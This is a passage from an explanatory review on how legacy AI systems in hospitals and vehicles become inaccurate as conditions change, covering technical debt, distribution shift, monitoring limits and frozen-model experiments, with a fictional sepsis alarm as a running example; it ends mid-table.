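# Legacy AI systems in conditions their designers did not anticipate: technical debt and failure in safety-critical use

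## What legacy AI systems are and what their designers assumed

A legacy AI system is one still in use whose model, data handling or hardware was designed for earlier conditions. Hospitals use AI to warn of deteriorating patients, and carmakers use it to steer and brake vehicles. These systems can stay in use for years while laboratories replace their equipment, doctors adopt new treatment rules and road crews move lanes. If nobody reviews a system in that time, its outputs may no longer suit current conditions.

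Whether a model is a legacy system depends more on whether its designers' assumptions still hold than on its age. A hospital can install a new model that is already outdated because the developer trained it on records from a time when doctors treated the disease differently. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which national regulators agree on common guidance, takes a similar approach to cybersecurity. Its *Principles and Practices for the Cybersecurity of Legacy Medical Devices* (2023) defines a legacy device as one that nobody can reasonably protect against current cybersecurity threats, so a fairly new device can qualify. The definition covers only security, but the same reasoning applies to AI models, which may be used on patients their developers did not anticipate, much as devices may face attacks their manufacturers did not anticipate. IMDRF also observes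 that devices often stay clinically useful for longer than manufacturers can support them, and that hospitals short of staff may keep them indefinitely.

A current example is a model for predicting sepsis, a reaction to infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail. Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, released the model in 2018 and a redesigned version in 2022. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organizations still used the original, while 95 used the new one, according to Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

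A use of AI is safety-critical if a wrong, late or missing output can lead to injury or death. The same model may therefore be safety-critical in an emergency department but not in a billing office. IMDRF uses a related term, "essential performance", for a clinical function whose loss or decline beyond the manufacturer's limits creates an unacceptable risk. It notes that keeping up this performance can require maintenance, repairs or upgrades. Staff may come to rely on a system that its makers meant only as an aid. The four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues could not run both versions of the sepsis model silently, side by side, because they depended on the models for clinical care.

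### A hospital alarm, part by part

A design assumption is something the designers took to be true of the world or of the inputs, whether or not they wrote it down. Suppose that a hospital installed a sepsis alarm in its emergency department in 2018 and has left it alone since. This alarm is fictional, but most of its details follow Sepsis Watch, a system that Duke University Hospital launched in November of that year. Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020), in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, describe how it worked. (Duke, unlike the fictional hospital, monitored and revised its system.)

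The alarm relies on software that copies new vital signs, laboratory results and drug records from the hospital's files every five minutes. The designers assumed that these entries would keep arriving on time, in the same fields and the same units. Even at Duke, the data failed to update once during a six-month pilot. Assumptions about timing can also fail when nothing is broken. Epic's newer model gives unreliable scores in the first hour of a visit if no blood count has come back. At the four health systems, between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases met the diagnostic criteria within that window. Slower laboratory results would presumably raise that share.

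The model turns the entries into a risk score. Its designers assumed that future patients and doctors would resemble those in the training records. The doctors matter because the inputs at Duke included clinical decisions, such as giving antibiotics or measuring lactate, a substance in the blood that tends to rise in severe illness. A lactate order is informative as long as doctors order the test when they suspect severe illness. If the fictional hospital later tests every arriving patient, the order no longer distinguishes sick patients from well ones. Duke's team also built its model for adults who had arrived at the hospital but had not yet been admitted to intensive care. A hospital that starts keeping intensive care patients in the emergency department because it lacks intensive care beds would be using such a model on patients outside that group.

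A score produces an alert only above a threshold. Duke's team chose its threshold partly by workload, after deciding that one nurse should ideally receive up to four high-risk alerts an hour. That choice depends on assumptions about how many patients arrive, how ill they are and who is on shift. A threshold also may not transfer between hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases with Epic's newer model, the health systems that Wong and colleagues studied would have needed thresholds ranging from 14 to 37 on the same 100-point scale.

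The alert then has to reach someone who can act on it. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* reports that an emergency physician may have 15 to 20 patients at a time and miss a notice that appears only in an open chart. The team behind the sepsis model sent its alerts to nurses instead, because nurses open charts frequently. This choice is sensible, but it depends on a habit that new record software or a new division of labour could change.

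At Duke, nurses from the rapid response team, who care for patients throughout the hospital, read the alerts on a tablet and phoned the emergency physician, who had to confirm each case before the patient went onto the treatment list. The nurses had all been trained in person. In the fictional hospital, the trained nurses have since left, and their successors know the alarm mainly for its false positives.

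Finally, the fallback is what a system does, or who takes over, when it cannot handle a situation. Sepsis Watch supplemented ordinary care. Emergency staff still carried out all diagnosis and treatment, so they could find sepsis the old way if the software stopped. This assumes that the old way remains in use. If the fictional hospital drops a routine nursing check because the alarm seems to cover it, the fallback weakens even though the software has not changed.

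Designers can write such assumptions down. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) gives the example of an object classifier whose developers assume good lighting. It advises them to record the assumption, check throughout operation that it still holds, and prepare measures in case it does not. Darkness is easy to notice, but a software engineer would probably not notice making several of the assumptions in the hospital alarm, such as those about who opens charts.

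### Technical debt

The idea of technical debt goes back to *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (Cunningham, 1992), a report on a program for managing cash investments. "Shipping first time code is like going into debt," wrote the programmer Ward Cunningham. A little debt speeds development if the programmers repay it promptly with a rewrite. Until they do, every minute they spend on code that is not quite right counts as interest, and the interest can eventually bring an organization to a standstill.

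In a video recorded in 2009 and transcribed on the subtitling site Amara, Cunningham said that programmers should write code that reflects their current understanding of a problem, even if that understanding is partial. Debt becomes a problem when they learn more but don't update the program to match. He rejected the view, held by many readers, that his metaphor was about sloppy work. Technical debt is now commonly used more broadly to mean the future cost and risk that shortcuts or postponed maintenance leave in a system.

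The 2009 account fits machine learning fairly well. A learned system's behaviour comes largely from data rather than from rules people write, so its fit with the world can worsen while the code stays the same. Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google argued in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) that such systems have all the maintenance problems of ordinary code plus a further set of their own. They wrote that the outside world is rarely stable, and that its changes create a continuing maintenance cost. *Towards CRISP-ML(Q)* (2020), a guide to running machine learning projects, attributes the decline of unmaintained models to changing data, ageing hardware and updates elsewhere in the system. In the fictional hospital, a new laboratory method creates the small job of checking the alarm against the new results, and each month that nobody does it adds to the debt.

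This debt is hard to see. According to *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), engineers who watch only standard software metrics, such as response times and error rates, may miss a decline in the model's behaviour. In *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues reviewed 60 studies and identified 31 types of AI technical debt. They note that it can stay hidden until performance drops or the system fails.

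The debt metaphor has two weaknesses that matter for safety. First, Sculley and colleagues concede that technical debt has no strict measure that a team could track over time, as it could track the balance of a loan, so researchers have to look for specific omissions, such as a test that nobody ran. Second, the people who take on technical debt may not be the ones it harms. Cunningham's programmers slowed down their own work, but when a hospital postpones a check on its alarm, the patients bear the risk.

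The term "technical debt" is useful only if it is limited to work that someone could have done but did not. If every mismatch between a model and the world counted as debt, the claim that debt causes failures after a change would be true by definition.

### Distribution shift and the operational design domain

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it receives in use. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* describes it as a difference in the joint probability distribution of the inputs *x* and the outcomes *y*. In health data, it can come from new clinical protocols, seasonal variation, changes in behaviour or recording errors.

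Engineers of automated vehicles state in advance the conditions in which a system is meant to operate, called its operational design domain. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, includes restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. Another vocabulary entry, *operational design domain*, gives the example of a feature that drives only on access-controlled freeways, in slow traffic and fair weather, where the lane markings are good and there is no construction. Under such a definition, a road can leave the domain when its lane markings wear off, even if the car has not changed.

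Guidance from the University of York calls for a vehicle to detect when the conditions that define its design domain no longer hold, and then to fall back, either by handing control to a human driver or by reaching a "minimum risk condition". A written definition of the domain does not by itself enable a vehicle to do this. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), an international standard for specifying design domains, does not include requirements for monitoring those conditions.

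A system can also be unsafe inside its design domain, because distribution shift can occur there too. For example, a new kind of electric scooter may appear on a road that meets every listed condition, and a vehicle that has never encountered one may misjudge it.

### Three causes of failure

When an old system fails in new circumstances, the circumstances may not be the cause. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses 283 reported cases to classify AI failures into four types: impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures after deployment, and misleading claims about what a product can do. Many of the products had never worked. For judging maintenance, though, it is more useful to divide failures by what people could have known, and when.

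Some failures come from conditions that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. A previously unknown disease might fill the emergency department with patients whose vital signs resemble sepsis. How far this excuses the hospital depends on how specifically the condition is described. Although nobody in 2018 could have named the disease, the hospital could have predicted that unusual patients would arrive one day and decided who had the authority to switch the alarm off.

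In other cases the condition was foreseeable, but people left it unhandled or unmonitored. The fictional laboratory orders a new analyser months ahead, but nobody tests the alarm, and the analyser reports one result in a different unit. Raji and colleagues describe a related failure in a smoke and carbon monoxide detector made by Nest Labs. Users could turn it off by waving a hand, and the company found in testing that they could also do so by accident. No sensor can recognize a gesture perfectly, but Raji and colleagues attribute the danger to the lack of a failsafe against a known kind of error.

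Finally, a system may never have worked well. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites earlier research on admitted patients in which Epic's original sepsis model, at standard settings, had a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. It missed about two out of three cases, and about seven out of eight alarms were false. A hospital that first measured this in its fifth year of use might conclude that the model had decayed, but it could not know without a measurement from the time of installation.

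These causes can occur together and be hard to tell apart, as with Epic's sepsis model. Wong and colleagues compared the original and new versions on the same patients, with thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases. Depending on the site, 7% to 14% of the original's alarms were correct, compared with 13% to 26% of the new version's. Organizations that keep the original may well be neglecting an available improvement. But the gap is not evidence that the original deteriorated with age, because it also did poorly in several earlier validations, and all four sites had tuned the new version to their own patients.

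### What would count as evidence

The claim at issue is that the same change in conditions does more harm when people have neglected a system's maintenance. This is narrower than claiming that old systems fail or that change causes failures.

Suppose two hospitals run the same alarm, and each misses 20 of every 100 sepsis cases. Both then replace their laboratory equipment. The hospital that tests and adjusts its alarm now misses 25 cases, and the one that does not misses 45. The effect of neglect is the difference between the two increases: (45 − 20) − (25 − 20) = 20 missed cases per 100. If both hospitals had ended up missing 45, maintenance would have made no difference. If the neglected alarm had already been missing 42 cases before the new equipment arrived, most of its misses would be due to the alarm being weak to begin with.

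Comparisons of this kind would be the best evidence for the claim. Trials in which overdue repairs restored performance would also support it, as would accident investigations that identified a specific postponed task that would have exposed the problem in time. The claim would be weaker if models left unchanged for years mostly stayed accurate, or if well-maintained systems failed just as badly when conditions changed. Failures caused by maintenance would also count against it. Sculley and colleagues warn that even correcting an input can damage a model that has adapted to the old error.

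Nearly all such evidence has two weaknesses. Hospitals that neglect their software may also be short of nurses, in which case their patients would fare worse whatever alarm the hospital used, or even without one. A less accurate model also may not injure more patients, because staff may catch what the software misses. To establish harm, an investigator has to trace the error through the alert, the staff's response and the fallback.

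## Theory: how an unchanged system becomes wrong and why it goes unnoticed

A frozen model, whose parameters stay fixed after deployment, always gives the same output for the same input. It can still become less accurate, because its accuracy depends on which inputs it receives and what the correct output for each one is, and both can change. Statistical theory describes how this happens and shows that a hospital or carmaker can learn only so much about it from the inputs alone. Because of technical debt, they often fail to learn even that much.

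### Three kinds of shift

X stands for a model's inputs and Y for the outcome it predicts. In the sepsis alarm, X is a patient's vital signs and test results, and Y is whether the patient has sepsis. P(X) describes how often each set of inputs occurs, P(Y) describes how often the outcome occurs, and P(Y|X) is the probability of the outcome given the inputs.

In covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Snow and fog have a similar effect on vehicle cameras, according to *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024). The change can also be slow. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of traffic camera lenses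 that wear gradually. A medical example would be an emergency department that starts receiving older patients after a neighbouring hospital closes, if patients with the same readings still run the same risk as before.

A model can become less accurate even when the relation it learned still holds, because it only approximates that relation and usually does so best where it had many training examples. Suppose a vehicle's pedestrian detector is right 95% of the time by day and 70% at night. With 10% of the driving at night, it is right 92.5% of the time overall. If the operator extends the service so that 40% of the driving is at night, its overall accuracy drops to 85%.

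In label shift, P(Y) changes, while P(X|Y), the pattern of inputs seen with each outcome, stays the same. *Doubly Flexible Estimation under Label Shift* (2023) gives the example of the start of the flu season, when pneumonia suddenly becomes more common but produces much the same symptoms as before. On the road, children might step off the kerb more often after a school opens, but still look the same to the camera.

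In concept drift, P(Y|X) itself changes. The *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, gives a medical example. Older blood tests for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, were positive almost only after a heart attack. Newer, more sensitive tests can be positive in various other conditions too, so a positive result in the record is now weaker evidence of a heart attack. Similarly, if a city bans right turns on red, a red light and an empty crossing look the same as before, but a car turning right now has to wait.

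These definitions overlap. By Bayes' rule, P(Y|X) = P(X|Y) × P(Y) / P(X), so label shift usually changes P(Y|X) as well. In flu season, for example, the same cough is more likely to mean pneumonia. The term "concept drift" is therefore clearer if kept for changes in P(Y|X) that a change in the outcome's frequency cannot explain. Of the other two, covariate shift is the natural assumption when the inputs cause the outcome, and label shift when the outcome causes the inputs, as diseases cause symptoms. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) extends the label shift assumption to recognition tasks, in which objects cause sensory observations.

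*A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* conjectures that different sources of shift occur together more often than not. Record-keeping is one reason. Finlayson and colleagues cite research on US insurance claims from when doctors and hospitals adopted a new edition of the international disease codes. The recorded prevalence of one in six diagnostic categories abruptly rose or fell by more than 20%, although patients' health had presumably not changed. A model that uses those codes would have received different inputs, and anyone using the codes to check its predictions would have had different outcomes to compare them with.

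### Why the same alarm is right less often

Label shift has a consequence that staff notice quickly, even if they cannot explain it. The share of alarms that are correct, the positive predictive value (PPV), depends on how common the disease is. Let *p* be the prevalence, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false positive rate. Among N patients, N*p* have sepsis and the alarm catches *s*N*p* of them. The other N(1 − *p*) do not have it, and the alarm wrongly flags *f*N(1 − *p*). Dividing correct alarms by all alarms, N cancels out:

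PPV = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

A sepsis alarm might have a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%. At a prevalence of 5%, 50 of every 1,000 patients have sepsis, and the alarm catches 40 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 others, so 40 of 135 alarms are correct, or about 30%. If an outbreak ends and prevalence falls to 2%, the same alarm catches 16 of 20 cases and flags 98 of the 980 others. Only 16 of 114 alarms are then correct, or about 14%.

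Roughly three alarms in ten used to lead nurses to a sick patient, and now one in seven does. A hospital that tracks only missed cases would see an improvement, because they fall from 10 to 4 per 1,000 patients. If prevalence instead rises to 10%, alarms look more trustworthy, because 80 of 170 (47%) are correct, but missed cases double from the original 10 to 20.

The formula is easier to interpret as the ratio of correct to false alarms, which is (*s*/*f*) × (*p*/(1 − *p*)). The first factor, here 8, describes the alarm, and the second describes the patients. For 30% of alarms to be correct again at a prevalence of 2%, the hospital would need to cut the false positive rate to about 3.9% without losing sensitivity. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but it normally loses some correct ones too.

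This calculation assumes that *s* and *f* stay fixed, but they may change, for instance if the remaining sepsis cases are milder and harder to detect. Even a perfectly maintained alarm would lose predictive value in the same way on the day prevalence fell, so the loss counts as technical debt only if the hospital never revisits the threshold.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

The effects of covariate shift are harder to predict, because two models that look identical in testing can respond to it differently. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training setting. Which model it returns depends on arbitrary details, such as the random numbers from which training starts.

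Their simplest example is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D for which a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of about β − 1/D, so early data can determine only this difference. For example, β = 0.4 with D = 5 and β = 0.3 with D = 10 both give a rate of 0.2 a day, so they fit the early weeks equally well. But if nobody intervenes, about 15% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 30% in the second.

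D'Amour and colleagues then looked for the same problem in larger systems, including medical models that predict kidney injury, classify skin conditions and detect diabetic damage in photographs of the retina. They trained ten versions of the retinal model that differed only in the random starting point of the final stage of training, and tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. Accuracy varied more between versions on the new camera than on the standard test set, and the smaller sample of images from that camera could not easily explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two versions gave about equally reliable risk estimates on the four familiar camera types, but their reliability differed markedly on the fifth.

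The kidney model predicts acute injury up to 48 hours ahead. The team trained 15 versions on records from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, using three network designs with five random starts each. On ordinary test data, all the versions scored between 34.59 and 36.61 on a scale that combines precision and sensitivity. When the researchers shifted the time of day in the test records and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis, the scores fell and varied more between versions. In two versions that differed only in their random start, the risk estimates changed far more in one than in the other, and their decisions reversed at mostly different points in patients' stays.

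These were artificial edits to old records, and no hospital moves its whole schedule by several hours. But hospitals do reschedule blood draws, and this could affect a model's predictions. Research that Finlayson and colleagues cite found that, for up to 86% of laboratory tests, when a doctor ordered the test was more useful for prediction than the result.

Underspecification makes it harder to say what caused a failure. If a hospital buys a new retinal camera and its diagnostic model starts to miss disease, the camera has exposed a weakness that dates from training, and another model trained the same way might have worked with it. The original test set could not have revealed the weakness, but testing on a few hundred labelled images from the new camera, which is a maintenance task, could have. Retraining alone is not enough, because a replacement with the same test score may have a different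 weakness. The hospital has to test the replacement under the new conditions too.

### What the inputs cannot reveal

The obvious way to catch a failing model is to compare its predictions with what happened. That takes labelled data, which are inputs paired with their true outcomes. A hospital gets inputs every few minutes but learns the outcomes late, and sometimes only if a doctor goes back through the charts. Working out the model's accuracy from the inputs alone would be convenient.

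Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that it is impossible in general to determine a model's accuracy on new data without outcomes for that data. Suppose an analyst knows everything about the original data, including outcomes, and everything about the new inputs. Without assumptions about the model, the analyst can determine its new accuracy only if this knowledge, combined with assumptions about the kind of shift, leaves just one possible relationship between inputs and outcomes, P(Y|X), in the new setting. That relationship would also determine the best possible model, so measuring the old model's accuracy is as hard as finding its ideal replacement.

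The sepsis alarm from the previous calculation shows why. Suppose it used to flag 135 of every 1,000 patients and now flags 170. The table sets out what has happened if the cause is label shift, which leaves the alarm's sensitivity and false positive rate unchanged, and if it is covariate shift, which leaves a flagged patient's chance of having sepsis unchanged.

| Per 1,000 patients | At installation | Later, if label shift | Later, if covariate shift |
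|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 135 | 170 | 170 |
| Patients with sepsis | 50 | 100 | 60 |
| Correct alarms | 40 | 80 | 50 |
| False alarms | 95 | 90 | 120 |
| Missed cases | 10 | 20 | 10 |

The alarm count is 170 in both cases, although in one sepsis has doubled and the hospital is missing twice as many patients, and in the other the hospital is mainly dealing with more false alarms. This example reduces each patient to flagged or not flagged, but more detail does not remove the problem. Garg and colleagues assume complete knowledge of how a continuous measurement is distributed, and they still find that any method that is right under covariate shift is wrong under label shift, and vice versa.

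The most extreme case is concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the hypothetical example of all cats becoming dogs overnight, and all dogs becoming cats, while their photographs stay the same. A previously accurate classifier would now mislabel every photograph, and nothing in the photographs would show it. More realistically, a new treatment could lower the risk of patients whose recorded measurements look the same as before.

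*A Concept for Efficient Scalability of Automated Driving* (2025) argues that, in practice, recognizing a shift is more important than determining its type. That is reasonable advice for deciding when to investigate, but the type can matter a great deal when judging whether an alarm is still safe to use, as the table shows.

Error estimates from unlabelled data can still be useful. Garg and colleagues propose one that relies on the model's confidence. If the model is wrong on 10% of labelled validation cases, the analyst finds the confidence level below which 10% of those cases fall. If 18% of later cases fall below the same level, the estimated error is 18%. This method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones on image and text benchmarks. But the researchers also prove that it must fail on some shifts, and an operator who sees only inputs cannot check whether the current shift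 is one of them.

Monitoring only the inputs for change can mislead in both directions. In *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026), a classifier distinguished driving scenarios recorded in different weeks with 53.4% accuracy, slightly better than chance. The paper notes that such a detectable shift need not change every performance measure by a similar amount. Conversely, *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* warns against treating similar-looking data as proof that no shift has occurred.

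Some failures therefore go unnoticed because no available signal would reveal them, and others because nobody set up a check. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) calls the first kind of blindness structural and the second incidental. Of the 36 publicly documented failures it classifies, 53% were silent, meaning that they came to light only weeks to months later, through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. The sample is small, one researcher assembled it from court records, regulatory filings and similar sources, and it could not include failures that nobody ever discovered. The distinction is more useful than the percentage. Only incidental blindness is technical debt in the sense used here, because someone could have set up the missing check with the signals available.

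### How debt makes a change dangerous

Sculley and colleagues drew on experience, not a count of failures, to describe mechanisms by which machine learning systems accumulate technical debt. Several of their examples involve models that engineers regularly retrain, so the mechanisms need some adjustment for a frozen model in a hospital or a car.

The simplest way an unchanged system becomes wrong is through an unstable data dependency, in which another team or system produces one of the model's inputs and changes it without considering the model. Even a change that improves the input can make the model less accurate. Finlayson and colleagues describe a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that suddenly deteriorated when its data source switched from one records program, CareVue, to another, MetaVision, which recorded the same measurements in a subtly different way. Researchers later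 modified the model's data input so that it worked with both programs. Sculley and colleagues suggest keeping a fixed copy of an input until someone has vetted the new version, though the copy can go out of date.

Inputs that hardly help a model also expose it to such changes. In an example from Sculley and colleagues, a company adopts new product numbers but keeps both the old and new numbers as inputs to its model. A year later someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, and predictions for older products fail. Removing the redundant input earlier would not have made the model less accurate.

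Fixed thresholds become dangerous when the mix of cases changes. Sculley and colleagues discussed thresholds that are set by hand and no longer fit after the model updates. In a frozen system, the threshold stops fitting because the patients change, as in the fall in prevalence from 5% to 2%. A change in staffing can have the same result if the hospital based its threshold on how many alerts one nurse could handle.

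Leftover code paths are branches that programmers added for an experiment or an earlier purpose and never removed. Keeping each one takes little effort, but as they accumulate, the number of possible interactions grows until nobody can test them all. A leftover path does no harm until a new input or setting activates it. Sculley and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly. The example comes from trading rather than a hospital alarm, but the mechanism does not depend on machine learning. The fictional hospital's alarm might contain a forgotten rule for a result code that its old laboratory used. The rule would matter only if the new laboratory reused that result code.

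Introducing a model can itself change the conditions in which it operates. In a feedback loop, the model influences the data that people later use to train or judge it. Dive into Deep Learning describes a lender that finds a link between footwear and repayment and starts approving applicants who wear Oxfords. Soon every applicant wears Oxfords, and footwear no longer predicts repayment. Suppose hospital nurses respond to sepsis alerts early enough to prevent some cases. A later review may count those alerts as false, and a model retrained on these records could learn to treat the warning signs as harmless. Sculley and colleagues also describe hidden loops, in which two systems affect each other through the world. A sepsis alarm and a separate bed-allocation tool could form such a loop if changing one alters which patients the other covers. These loops are harder to detect when they act slowly,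 as they may when people rarely update the model.

The remaining mechanisms make repairs dangerous. Sculley and colleagues call the first one "entanglement" and sum it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model weighs its inputs jointly, so an engineer cannot change one and assume that the rest will work as before. If the fictional hospital replaces its lactate test and retrains the alarm, the weight on blood pressure may change too, including for patients whose lactate nobody measured. The hospital must therefore retest the entire model after changing any single input.

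Correction cascades make it risky to update a base model. Suppose the hospital acquires a children's clinic and, instead of building a new alarm, trains a small second model to adjust the original model's scores for children. If the supplier later fixes errors in the original, the second model will still correct for them, and the combined results for children may get worse. When several corrections are stacked, improving any one part can make the whole system worse, which Sculley and colleagues call an "improvement deadlock".

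Undeclared consumers are people or programs that use a model's output without its owners knowing. For example, a ward manager might build a spreadsheet that assigns beds using the sepsis score. This becomes dangerous when the owners replace or retire the model, or change the scale of its scores, because they don't know to warn the manager.

Entanglement, correction cascades and undeclared consumers make it hard to predict what a fix will break, so an engineer may be right to put off maintenance on a working alarm this month. But the laboratory, the patients and the software around the alarm will keep changing, and each postponement leaves more changes to deal with at once.

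### Systems built on language models and agents

Recent work extends the idea to systems that use large language models, and to agents, which plan and carry out tasks with software tools. Developers steer many of these systems with prompts, which are written instructions. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) defines prompt debt as the liability that builds up when prompts have no owner, tests or documentation. Examples include a phrase whose purpose nobody remembers and a prompt that works only with a particular version of a model. Because prompts are in ordinary language, they look self-explanatory. The paper cites research by Aljohani and Do, who searched more than 93,000 files for places where developers admitted to debt. Prompt problems were the largest category specific to language models, though such a search finds only the debt that developers noticed and wrote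 down.

Prompt debt often becomes dangerous because the supplier changes the model. A hospital that uses a language model over the internet may alter nothing for a year while the supplier updates the model, so the system changes but looks unchanged to the hospital. Bajaj lists such silent updates as a type of model drift.

Hydari, Iqbal and Ramasubbu (2026), in *Modeling Agentic Technical Debt and Stochastic Tax*, put this into an equation. They score each part of an agent system from 0 (well controlled) to 1 (severe debt), and update the score each period:

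next score = (1 − φR) × current score + αXQ(1 − G) + ζVE

Here R is the effort spent on repairs, X the pressure to make changes, Q the share of changes that are shortcuts, and G the quality of oversight. V is how much the supplier's platform changes and E how exposed the system is to those changes. The Greek letters are weights. If nobody repairs or changes anything, R and X are zero, but debt still grows by ζVE. With a starting score of 0.2 and growth of 0.1 a quarter, debt reaches 0.6 after a year. These numbers are illustrative, and Hydari and colleagues demonstrate their framework on a simulated accounts department.

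They also separate debt from what they call a stochastic tax, the recurring work of keeping an unpredictable agent within acceptable limits. A team can reduce debt by tidying its prompts and documenting its tools, but it will still have to monitor the agent, repeat failed runs and pass doubtful cases to people, because the same request can lead to different actions on different days. A failure in a well-kept agent system may therefore result from this variability rather than neglect.

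Agents add further places for debt to build up. In *From AI Technical Debt to Agentic Technical Debt*, Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026) take the 31 debt types from their earlier review and work out what each might look like in an agent system. Agents keep memories between tasks and pass work to one another, so an outdated entry in one agent's memory could lead several others to make mistakes. The paper is conceptual and does not measure how often such problems happen or whom they harm. Direct evidence was still limited in mid-2026. The research plan *Watts and Debts of Agentic Frameworks* (2026) states that no study had yet examined the debt that developers of agent systems admit to.

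### The cost of finding out late

The shift in conditions determines how wrong a system becomes, and maintenance largely determines how long it stays wrong. An example with round numbers shows how the two combine.

Suppose 10 patients with sepsis arrive at the fictional hospital each day and the alarm catches 8. The laboratory then starts reporting lactate in millimoles per litre instead of milligrams per decilitre. The numbers become about nine times smaller, so a worrying result of 36 is now reported as 4. The alarm, built for the old scale, treats 4 as very low. It now misses 3 more of the 10 patients each day.

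Extra missed cases = cases per day × increase in the share missed × days until someone corrects it

If the hospital finds and fixes the error in 3 days, the alarm misses 10 × 0.3 × 3 = 9 extra cases. If it takes 90 days, the alarm misses 270 extra cases, even though the technical fault is the same. The slower response accounts for 261 of these, because 9 would have been missed even with a 3-day fix. The hospital could have avoided all 270 by testing the alarm before the laboratory switched units. The alarm was already missing 2 cases a day before the switch, so it would have missed another 180 over the 90 days anyway. Blaming all 450 missed cases on the new units or on poor maintenance would therefore be an overstatement.

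This error is easy to find. A daily check of the average lactate value would show it falling to about a ninth of its usual level. Counting missed cases would also reveal the error. In 3 days the hospital sees about 30 sepsis cases, of which the alarm would normally miss 6, give or take 2. Fifteen misses would stand out clearly, so statistical difficulty would not explain a 90-day delay in finding the error. At a small hospital with one case a day, collecting 30 cases would take a month, and a check on the inputs would be much more valuable.

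Other changes are harder to detect. If a new treatment changes what the same readings imply, the average lactate may stay the same, and the hospital has to wait until it learns which patients had sepsis. Even excellent maintenance can't avoid that delay. The example also counts missed alerts rather than injured patients.

### Is every failure debt?

Even if debt covers only work that someone could have done, the metaphor is open to the serious objection that, after any accident, an investigator can think of a task that would have prevented it and call the failure to do it debt.

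One way to distinguish technical debt from an ordinary flaw is to require that the developers took it on knowingly. *A Survey of Algorithm Debt in Machine and Deep Learning Systems* (Simon, Hettiarachchi and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to inefficient algorithms. Under its definition, an inefficiency is debt if the developers consciously accepted a weaker solution in return for something else, such as meeting a deadline. A comment in the code promising to improve it later is typical evidence. An inefficiency that nobody was aware of at the time is just a flaw.

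This rule prevents relabelling after the fact, but it is too narrow for safety. A hospital that never considered whether a new analyser might affect its alarm would have no debt, because it made no conscious trade-off, while a more careful hospital that wrote the check down and postponed it would have some. The rule would also exclude most prompt debt, which, according to *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting*, developers seldom admit to.

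A better test is whether someone could have named the task before the failure, using what was known then, and whether doing it would have prevented or shortened the failure. The change of units passes this test because the laboratory knew about it in advance and checking the alarm against the new results was an obvious step. Leaving the threshold alone for years after prevalence falls is also debt, though the fall itself is not. An undetectable weakness in a retinal model becomes debt once the clinic buys a new camera and nobody tests the model on its images. If a new disease changes what the inputs mean before any outcomes are available, the early errors are not debt, though the lack of a plan for switching the system off might be.

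The test still leaves room for hindsight. A hospital has time for only a few of the thousands of checks it could run, and after an accident the one that mattered looks obvious. The most convincing evidence is therefore a record from before the failure, such as a list of overdue tasks, a warning from a supplier or a maintenance schedule that nobody followed. Researchers could also use such records to compare neglected and well-maintained systems that face the same change. Studying only the systems that failed is not enough, because those that did well may have had just as many overdue tasks.

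The comparison with a loan also misleads about timing. A borrower pays interest every month, but a hospital that skips checks on its alarm may have no trouble for years and then serious trouble in the week the laboratory changes its units. In that respect, neglecting maintenance is more like going without insurance, and several years without trouble are weak evidence that a system is in good order.

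## Experiments: frozen models tested on later data

Theory explains how a frozen model can become less accurate, but not how much accuracy a typical model loses or how quickly. Researchers can estimate both without putting a model into service, by training it on old records up to a chosen date, freezing it, and testing it on records from later periods. For a sepsis alarm, they might train on patients admitted up to 2012 and count the errors among patients from 2015 and 2018.

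If errors increase, the model may be out of date, or the later patients' outcomes may be harder to predict. To tell these apart, researchers train another model on recent data and test both on the same recent patients. If the new model does just as badly, the older model's age is not the problem.

### How to read a temporal drift matrix

In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) arrange such results in a grid they call a temporal drift matrix. Entry M*ij* measures how well a model trained on all data up to period *i* performs on data from period *j*. The table below uses invented figures for the percentage of patients a model classifies correctly.

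| Trained on data up to | Tested on 2012 | Tested on 2015 | Tested on 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
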